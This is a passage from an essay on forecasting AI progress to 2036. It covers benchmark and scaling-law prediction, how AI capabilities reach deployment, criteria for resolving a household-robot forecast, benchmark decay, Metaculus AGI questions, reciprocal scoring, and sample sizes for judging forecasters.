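where y is the score on the task, x measures how badly the model predicts a fixed set of texts, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) fitted it closely. On others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern.

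The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved smoothly while another's went up and down, and one difference between the set-ups was the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may solve some of these problems, and that they may have missed biases shared by the two projects whose data they used.

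#### How predictable tasks have become

More recent results are better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute. Across 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, scores on several popular benchmarks followed a predictable curve. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also uses the length of the text the model receives, and its formula held over a thousandfold range of training compute.

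*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's later scores, rather than choosing one curve for every task. The network's inputs are the model's scores so far and its loss on individual pieces of text. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on tasks and types of model that were not in its training data.

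These errors are small, though an average over 66 tasks could hide a few bad misses. The larger limitation for ten-year forecasts is that all of these methods need an existing test and a familiar kind of model. In 2016, for example, nobody had a series of scores for chatbots writing history essays. The methods also predict what a given amount of training will achieve, so a forecaster still has to work out when someone will do that much training.

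Even a single ability can be predictable when a series of past measurements exists. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Their book came out in 1995, only two years earlier, but the example suggests that a long record of measurements matters more than whether the forecast is about one thing or many. Albright's better results for computing and communications suggest the same.

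### Small errors in a growth rate

Even a trend with a long record can be unreliable when extended ten years. A thousandfold increase in an ability, by some measure, is about ten doublings. If the ability doubles every seven months, that takes about 70 months. If it doubles every four months, it takes about 40. Both rates might look plausible to someone with a few years of noisy data.

The gap is much larger if the forecast is about the level on a fixed date. Over ten years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the level by about 145,000 and a four-month doubling time by about a billion, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one is off by a factor of more than 7,000.

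In this respect, forecasting a single capability can be easier than forecasting a trend. A capability that needs a thousandfold increase will arrive within ten years at either rate, but within five years only at the faster one. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters most when forecasting capabilities expected close to the deadline, which are often the ones people argue about.

New ideas can also break a trend. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun resources and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how much later discoveries would increase food production. Other trends are steadier because people work to keep them going. Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a regular curve, and the semiconductor industry later wrote that curve into its official plans, according to Gruetzemacher and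 colleagues. Part of the curve's later regularity may come from companies trying to keep up with it, whereas no industry has coordinated around how fast robots fold shirts.

### Which abilities come first

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that how hard a task is for a person is a misleading guide to how hard it will be for a machine, though people often use it as one. He observed that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent. We are therefore much better at picking up a cup than at reasoning, which is why reasoning feels harder to us.

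The 2016 survey gives Moravec's paradox some support. The researchers expected AI to handle laundry long before the Putnam competition. A forecaster who relied only on the paradox would have correctly predicted that mathematics would come first.

The idea that machines struggle with what small children find easy does worse on other tasks. Small children recognise objects easily, yet Brooks dates neural networks' takeover of image labelling to 2012, long before any system could win a mathematics contest. Movement doesn't fit neatly either, since robots' legs have improved sooner than their hands.

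Critics also object that the examples used as evidence are hand-picked. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as checking whether two short words are the same, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Discussions of the paradox leave these out. There is also no agreed list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so it is hard to tell whether difficulty for humans is a poor guide to difficulty for computers or whether the exceptions are just more memorable.

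The order could also reflect how much data exists for each skill. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, code and prose that a model can learn from, but have recorded far less about what their fingers do when they fold a shirt. This explanation also fits images, since the internet has many captioned photographs. It implies that robots' hands could improve quickly once companies have collected enough data, whereas Moravec's explanation gives less reason to expect that. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the results so far, and neither gives a date for when a particular capability will arrive.

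### From working machine to product

Many forecasts are about whether a product will exist or be in common use, which takes more than a working machine. Suppose a capability has a 60% chance of existing by 2036 and, if it exists, a 50% chance of being on sale by then. The chance that it will be on sale by 2036 is then 30%.

Cost is one obstacle. An 8,000-dollar folding robot that lasts five years costs a household about 31 dollars a week, or 15 dollars a load for a family that washes twice a week. Many families would rather fold the clothes themselves. The law can also restrict where people use a machine, as it does with the small flying machines allowed only over water or private farmland. Liability matters more as mistakes become more serious. If a robot tears a shirt, its maker only has to replace the shirt. A robot that drops an elderly person could ruin the company, so it has to be far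 more reliable before anyone will sell it.

In his essay on four time scales, Brooks argues that people regularly underestimate these delays. His main software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Companies were selling versions of it 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows dominated the market. Linux, a free version, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs on billions of mobile devices and most of the machines behind internet services. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks writes that a contribution he made 40 years ago, to a field now important for drones and farm robots, took 30 years to start becoming practical.

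Unix is a strange example, though, because for much of that time people could buy other operating systems that did a similar job. The delay shows how long one competitor took to win rather than how long the ability took to reach people. Brooks also traces today's neural networks back through a model of 1960 to one of 1943, and describes language models as sixty years in the making. That history is fair, but Brooks could choose its starting point only because neural networks had since succeeded. A forecaster in 2026 can't tell which of today's decades-old laboratory ideas will eventually work.

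Brooks's distinction between research and deployment is more convincing than his exact numbers. He describes a "gold rush" after an idea first works, when major variations on it appear every six months or so. Someone who expects the same pace in hospitals or on building sites will expect products too soon. One reader of the essay suggested separating a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and a rollout to other sites, because all three get called "deployment" but take very different amounts of work. Another listed integration, liability and habit as sources of delay that a demonstration doesn't test. All these delays make forecasts that a product will *not* be common by some date, like many of Brooks's, more likely to come true.

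### What the lists leave out

A hit rate covers only the developments a forecaster listed, so it doesn't show how many important ones the forecaster missed. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 developments and 45 of them happen. If people later agree on the 60 most important developments of the period, and 15 of those were on the list, the hit rate is 45% but the forecaster anticipated only a quarter of the important developments. None of the hit rates for Kahn and Wiener, Kurzweil or the science-fiction writers measure this share.

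The 2016 survey had separate tasks for essays, translation and simple Python code, but none for one program that could do all three. Scoring each task separately gives some idea of the progress by 2026, but it misses what most people would probably consider the main change, which is that a single program can do them all.

Some abilities go unnoticed even after they exist. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts almost any input, so nobody may know what it can do until someone tries. The video game AI Dungeon used GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli's team also found that larger language models were increasingly able to work as simple recommendation systems, a use that researchers had rarely studied. If a model's own makers don't know all its abilities, a panel forecasting ten years earlier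 has little chance of listing them.

A trend forecast is partly protected from what the forecaster leaves out. A forecast of computing costs covers the effect of every invention that makes computing cheaper, including those nobody foresaw. A forecast of average benchmark scores is less protected, because the average covers only tasks for which someone has written a test.

Omissions are hard to measure fairly because someone has to decide which developments mattered, usually after learning how things turned out. The assessor's opinion of the forecaster can then bias the choice toward developments the forecasts included or ones they missed.

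### What better method can change

Joint conditions are probably the easiest problem to reduce. A forecaster can write the conditions down, estimate each one given the others, and look for other routes to the same result. Comparing a broad claim with a narrower version should also help, since Tversky and Kahneman's students made no mistakes about the 4:00 and 4:06 miles. Forecasting separately whether an ability exists, is sold, and is commonly used removes much of the confusion over deployment, although laws and demand in 2036 will still be hard to predict.

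A forecaster can't eliminate uncertainty about a rate but can express it as a probability. Suppose a capability needs a thousandfold increase within five years, and any doubling time between four and seven months seems equally likely. The capability arrives in time if the doubling time is six months or less, so the probability is about two-thirds. Forecasting 67% is much safer than choosing one rate and saying yes or no. Better measurement can similarly help forecasters assign probabilities to individual tasks, at least over the few years for which a curve is likely to hold.

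Better forecasting technique can help much less with new ideas and omissions. A forecaster can name results instead of methods, spread the dates widely, and set aside some probability for developments that aren't on the list, but these steps don't reveal what the new ideas will be. It is harder to judge whether technique can help predict the order in which abilities arrive. That order may become more predictable if researchers learn how much of it depends on data, but for now forecasters have only rules of thumb with many exceptions.

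Making every forecast later or less confident would not fix every error. It would have helped Kahn and Wiener, who were far too sure of almost everything. But making the 2016 survey's forecasts later would have moved the date for folding laundry in the right direction and the date for the Putnam competition further in the wrong one.

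## How to write a forecast for 2036 that can be scored fairly

The forecast "Home robots will do the housework by 2036" resembles the entries on the old technology lists, and nobody could score it fairly. Robot vacuum cleaners have done some of the housework for two decades, so a generous reader could call it true already, while a strict reader could require a robot that leaves the household nothing to clean. The forecaster has to choose between such readings in 2026, before anyone knows which one will make the forecast look best.

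### Demonstration, product or wide use

One of the main choices is how widely a home robot must be used for the forecast to count as correct. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" in its guide *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expanding, and they would come months apart. For home robots, the gap between a first demonstration and common use could be decades.

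"A product exists" is too weak a test for 2036 because it is already true. The start-up 1X rents out a humanoid robot capable of household work for $499 a month, according to Fortune (2026), and Isaac 0 folds laundry in Californian homes. A forecast about a product therefore has to state how well the product will work.

Wide use is much further off. Fortune reports a Bank of America projection that companies will ship 1.2 million humanoid robots in 2030, up from 90,000 in 2026. Even if all of them went to American homes, fewer than 1% of US households would get one that year.

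The safest approach is to write a separate forecast for each level. The version below is for a product.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2036, households in at least one country can buy or rent a robot that has passed the test below. |
| Test | The robot attempts ten set chores in each of 20 homes that are new to it and its makers, and completes at least 190 of the 200. Only a model's first full test counts. |
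| Speed | No chore takes more than three times as long as it takes the person who normally does it. |
| Human help | Someone in the home may give instructions before a chore. Nobody may control the robot or answer its questions during one. |
| Source | A report by a consumer-testing organisation that takes no money from robot makers. |
| Fallback | If no such organisation has run the test, the judge decides from the published evidence whether a robot on the market would more likely than not have passed. |
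| Judge | A named person, with a named deputy. |
| Dates | 10% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2035, 90% by the end of 2050. |

The numbers in the test are partly arbitrary, but the forecaster can work out what they would mean in practice. A robot that completes 190 of 200 chores has a 95% success rate. If a household gives it five chores a day, it will fail about once every four days, which many people would tolerate. At 90%, it would fail every other day.

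Without the rule about the first test, makers could keep trying until they passed. A robot that succeeds 92% of the time has about a 7% chance of completing at least 190 of 200 chores by luck. If its maker could run ten tests and publish the best one, the chance would rise to about 50%.

The line on human help is meant to prevent a dispute like the one over Brooks's driverless taxis, which arose largely because his 2018 forecast didn't mention remote staff. It rules out both remote advice and remote control. Testers can't see remote help from inside the home, so they would need the maker's record of every remote session.

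FutureSearch suggests checking the wording by reading the reasons forecasters give for their answers. If the forecasters mostly argue about what the question means, the criteria aren't precise enough. A forecaster could also invent a few possible outcomes for 2036, such as a robot that passes every test but needs a person to plug it in, and see whether several friends score each one the same way.

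### Years for readers, probabilities for the score

The 10%, 50% and 90% years show how uncertain the forecaster is, and they prevent the forecaster from excusing a miss by saying that only the timing was off. But an assessor shouldn't calculate a Brier score directly from them, because the forecaster chose the years.

Suppose the assessor scores the statement "10% by the end of 2030". An honest forecaster expects a penalty of

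0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Someone who wrote "10% by next Tuesday" would expect a score of only 0.01, since the robot almost certainly won't arrive by then. Moving the 90% date to the year 2500 works similarly.

The remedy is to also give probabilities for years set by someone else or shared by all forecasters. This forecaster might say 15% by the end of 2031, 55% by the end of 2036 and 75% by the end of 2041. If the robot arrives in 2038, those forecasts score 0.02, 0.30 and 0.06. Giving both kinds of answer also exposes the framing effect from the 2016 survey. A forecaster whose years imply 55% for 2036, but who says 30% when asked directly, can resolve the contradiction before publishing.

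### Sources that won't last ten years

A named source can fail even over a few months. Bosse and colleagues' checker annulled two questions because the permitted sources did not publish the data needed to resolve them.

AI benchmarks are especially short-lived. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that the industry had used to compare models, and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

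That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored well below 100%, and one that had memorised the expected answers might have scored higher. Someone who forecast "95% on SWE-bench Verified by 2035" would not have been forecasting coding skill.

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best AI model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But Epoch AI had by then corrected the set, and the new version had 43 problems. Counting the seven missing problems as failures would lower the score to about 84%. A forecast that AI would pass 50% is correct either way, but a forecast that it would pass 90% is correct only if the missing problems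 are excluded.

AI can also reach the level people forecast while a forecasting survey is still open. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the evaluation group METR put the figure at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached three hours and six minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

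Some forecasters allow for the possibility that existing tests won't be able to measure the result they predict. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability would reach 24 hours by December. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure this length, and her upper estimate was that the true figure would be too long for METR to determine precisely.

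The criteria for a ten-year benchmark forecast should name a successor to use if the benchmark closes, and state whether a corrected version replaces the original. If every other fallback fails, a person has to decide the outcome. The housework forecast goes to its judge quickly because no consumer group has promised to run the test, and if nobody ran it, the forecast would otherwise be scored as if no robot could pass.

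### Answering complaints in advance

If the robot arrives, some readers in 2036 will say that everyone saw it coming. The best way to check that claim is to look at the probabilities other people gave in 2026. The forecaster can collect these by showing the exact wording to a hundred people and keeping their answers, or can use an existing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Forecasting sites already use such baselines. Good Judgment Open, for example, ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd (*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*). The forecaster should choose the crowd before seeing its answers, because robotics students and retired plumbers would give different baselines.

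Publishing the whole list at once stops the forecaster from quietly dropping the misses and critics from quoting only three bad items out of fifty. There has to be a dated copy that the forecaster can't edit, because an item's wording can change before it is scored. Cotra's January post gave AI about a 20% chance of winning at the video game Slay the Spire 2 as often as "a top player". When she checked her forecasts in August, Planned Obsolescence stated the same item as a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours". This may only spell out what she had meant, and AI was well short of either standard. In a closer case, the added 50 hours could have determined whether AI met the standard.

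Written reasons help readers tell insight from luck. Suppose a forecaster writes that robots will learn housework from recordings of people doing it, and that the main obstacle is hands that wear out. If robots arrive by that route in 2034, the success is stronger evidence of insight than if they arrive by a route the forecaster had dismissed, as happened with Brooks and language models. The reasons should include dated intermediate predictions, such as that a robot hand will survive a year of daily use by 2029. The reasons shouldn't affect the Brier score, because an assessor could then reward a good story over a good forecast. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a separate measure of how well forecasters predict each other's judgments of which explanations are insightful.

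The usual way to rescue a failed forecast is to reinterpret it, so the forecaster needs rules for outcomes that are late, partial or under another name:

- A robot that passes in 2037 is a miss for 2036. It counts towards the separate forecast for 2041.
- A robot that completes 180 of the 200 chores has not passed, and the forecast gets no partial credit.
- The machine counts whatever people call it and whatever shape it has, including a set of smaller machines that one company sells together.
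- If people stop doing a chore for another reason, such as cheap laundry services, that doesn't count.

Cotra's August check shows why such rules are useful even within a single year. She had given AI a 20% chance of writing a mathematics paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that it still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. If the year had ended in August, the forecast would have scored 0.64 if judged on the mathematics and 0.04 if judged on its literal wording.

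Using several independent assessors shows how much a verdict depends on who makes it. Five people could judge the same evidence without knowing the forecaster's name or probabilities. If they split three to two, readers should see the score under both verdicts. Some disagreement will remain even when the question is carefully worded. Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents to settle their 1,499 questions, and the agents disagreed on 131 of them. Two of the agents were copies of the same model with the same instructions, yet they disagreed with each other on 70 questions.

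### A question whose wording and purpose came apart

Metaculus has a well-known example of precise criteria that have aged badly. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked the site's users when one system would pass four tests. About 1,700 people had answered by late 2025. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question, gives the criteria in full. The system has to:

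- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
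- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

That early version called such a system "an artificial general intelligence". The later title calls it "weakly general", although the tests were the same at first. The author may have decided that the original label was too strong.

Chatbots in 2026 are far beyond the SAT in mathematics, but that doesn't settle the question. Developers train them on much of the internet, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and are unlikely to publish a list. Later quotations of the criteria leave out the limit on training data, so Metaculus seems to have dropped it. That was sensible, but it means that people forecasting today are answering a different question from the one people answered in 2020.

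The Turing test is awkward too. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge trying to expose the machine. Commercial chatbots are easy to expose because they admit to being AI and refuse requests that an ordinary person would answer differently. A company could train a model to hide this, but it has little reason to.

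Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (March 2026) relayed a social media claim that AI had arguably met all the criteria except the video game. According to the claim, GPT-4.5 met the criterion for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. The question requires a single system, so three different models wouldn't be enough, though a current model could probably match GPT-3 and GPT-4 on their tests.

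The criteria could also fail in the opposite direction. A laboratory could train an existing model specifically on the four tests, and the model could pass them without getting any better at other things.

The median date on Metaculus was April 2027 in a copy from August 2025, and October 2027 two months later. By July 2026, the site's list of questions showed August 2028. The date had moved 16 months later in 11 months, even though AI was progressing rapidly. This was probably because forecasters read the criteria more closely and doubted that anyone would bother to run the tests, though they may instead have become more pessimistic about AI. The date is therefore hard to use as evidence about AI itself.

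If there is a dispute, the question's author and two experts of his choice vote on it. This guarantees a verdict, but nobody can know in 2026 whether the voters will follow the question's wording or its purpose. A forecaster can avoid that uncertainty by writing "the wording decides" into the criteria. The judge can also note whether the purpose was met, which may interest readers more than the score.

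### Asking a panel

Alternatively, a forecast can make people's judgment the test from the start. Muehlhauser calls this the "human judge" approach and thinks it could make almost any vague forecast scorable, though often at too high a cost.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To count, a system has to be on the market, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050.

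The year 2050 applies only if the agreement happens at all, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Extending the experts' other answers in a straight line puts even odds in the late 2050s. Both figures are approximate because they involve multiplying medians from separate questions. The Institute's post also defines the system in two different ways, as one that beats the 90th percentile in every occupation and, in a footnote, as one that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of tasks.

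A panel can't become obsolete the way SWE-bench Verified did, and one stubborn member can't decide the outcome. But its members may change their idea of general intelligence as machines improve, and the panel in 2050 will be mostly different people. They will also know how things turned out, so they will be subject to hindsight bias.

Forecasts of a panel's verdict also differ from forecasts of the event. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that robots will be doing the housework by 2036. They expect a panel to recognise this 90% of the time if it is true, and to announce it wrongly 15% of the time if it isn't. Their forecast of the panel's verdict should be

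0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.375,

which is noticeably higher than their real belief. The Institute met a related problem in an earlier survey. It had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and its report first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers complained, but some of the experts may have misread the question as well. Asking separately for the forecaster's own belief and for the panel's verdict would avoid this.

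### Scoring a forecast before its date

A score that comes in 2036 is little help to someone deciding in 2027 whom to trust. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort before the outcome is known. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

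The reasoning is that people who can't communicate have to look for an answer the others will also find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the natural choice is the most accurate answer.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all write 0, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to the same number, the others can only win by doing it too.

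In Karger and colleagues' first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, a little under four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and told one that prizes would depend on the Brier score, another on reciprocal scoring and the third on a lottery. A small group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament, also took part. The table gives median errors, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower is better.

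| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as the Brier score on people's middle estimates (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on their whole range of estimates (p = 0.03). It beat the lottery on both, which suggests that people try harder when they expect to be scored this way.

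However, the experiment is weaker support for the method than it looks. People in the reciprocal group had to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who were trying to predict the real outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to proxy scoring, a different method in which a trusted forecast stands in for the truth. The experiment didn't test whether two teams that only predict each other will settle on an accurate answer. Karger and colleagues used two such teams in a second study, on the effects of Covid policies, but there was no observable outcome to compare their answers with.

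They also discuss four ways the method can go wrong. People may adjust their answers because they expect the other team to be biased, ignore evidence that the other team won't have, put in little effort, or cheat by contacting a friend on the other side. To address the second problem, they recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the score depends on the team's median, so the person who finds the article also has to persuade many of the others.

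The most serious weakness of reciprocal scoring for long-range AI forecasts is that it rewards an error everyone shares. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam competitors within ten years. Suppose someone had said 60%. Reciprocal scoring against a team with a median of 5% would have given that person a penalty of 0.55² = 0.30. Once AI succeeded, the Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.16 for that person and 0.90 for the team. Reciprocal scoring is reasonable as an interim measure, provided that a score based on the actual outcome replaces it in 2036.

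### Scoring five forecasts

The next table has five forecasts for the end of 2036, a baseline from a 2026 poll, and the outcomes, all of them invented. "The test" is the 20-home test above.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Poll | Outcome | Forecaster's score | Poll's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any robot, even a prototype, passes the test | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Households can buy or rent a robot that has passed | 55% | 45% | No | 0.303 | 0.203 |
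| 10% of US households use such a robot weekly | 10% | 25% | No | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| A robot folds mixed laundry as fast as a shop employee | 85% | 70% | Yes | 0.023 | 0.090 |
| Households can buy or rent a robot that lifts a person out of bed | 15% | 20% | No | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.080** | **0.111** |

The forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.080/0.111, or about 0.28. It would be 0.68 against a baseline of 50% for every item, so the baseline has to be recorded beforehand.

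Counting hits gives the opposite ranking. If any probability above 50% counts as a "yes", the poll was right about all five items and the forecaster about only four. The forecaster gets the better Brier score because the forecaster was closer on four items and only slightly worse on the other.

The second item could easily lead to a dispute. Suppose a company has sold a robot that passed, but only to 300 customers by invitation. If the assessors count that as "households can buy or rent", the forecaster's average improves to 0.060, the poll's worsens to 0.131, and the skill score nearly doubles to 0.55. The criteria should include a minimum number of customers or require that any household in the country can order the robot.

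Even without a dispute, five forecasts prove very little. Suppose the poll's probabilities were exactly right, so the forecaster's changes only made things worse. The forecaster would still beat the poll about 43% of the time. (This allows for the overlap between the first three items, since each can happen only if the one before it does, and treats the last two as independent.)

### How many forecasts are enough

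A simple calculation gives the size of list that an assessor needs. Suppose that 70% of a forecaster's claims come true in the long run. To measure that rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

independent forecasts. With five, the margin is 40 points either way. Measuring the rate to within five points takes more than 300.

AI forecasts are rarely independent, though. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.05, the margin with 80 forecasts is about 22 points instead of ten. Adding more forecasts about household robots then helps less than adding forecasts on unrelated subjects, such as drug discovery or translation.

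A long list also takes a lot of time to assess. In Bosse and colleagues' study, an expert with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes to settle each question. At that speed, five assessors who each worked through 80 forecasts would need about 87 hours in total, and evidence about a forecast from ten years earlier probably takes longer to find. To save time, one person could settle the obvious items and send the rest to the full group, as long as the forecaster doesn't choose which items are obvious.

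One person can hardly build a convincing record from ten-year forecasts alone. Someone who publishes 80 forecasts in 2026 gets one set of results in 2036, after their methods and opinions have probably changed. Forecasts for 2027 and 2029 on the same subjects give earlier feedback on calibration, but they are much weaker evidence of who is right over ten years.

### What a precise test can miss

Making a forecast precise can change what it is about. "A computer will beat the world chess champion" was easy to score, but many people cared about it because they mistakenly thought a machine would need general intelligence to do it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that the computer that beat the reigning champion lacked the general intelligence even to play checkers.

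The problem may be worse for AI than for other subjects. Cotra notes that she chose her 2026 tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems. Developers can train a model on a task with a clear test, but it is harder to train one to judge what a family would like done with the spare room. Precise forecasts may therefore come true sooner than the wider change that people wanted to know about.

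The housework test has the same weakness. A company could train its robot on the ten chores until it passed and sell a machine that can't do an eleventh. The forecaster can make this harder by publishing five of the chores and sealing the other five. One way to seal them is to publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden list, a short code that can later prove the list hasn't changed without revealing its contents. Hiding chores wouldn't help if robots passed without being trained specifically for the test but families found them too noisy or disliked having a camera in the bedroom.

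It therefore makes sense to pair the precise forecast with a trend forecast on the same subject. The US government's American Time Use Survey records how many minutes a day people spend on housework. A forecaster could give a probability that the average will fall by a quarter between 2026 and 2036. The average would reflect the effect of kinds of robots nobody has thought of yet, but it would also fall if people ate out more or cleaned less. If a robot passes the 20-home test but the minutes hardly change, the product forecast has come true even though people still do most of the housework.
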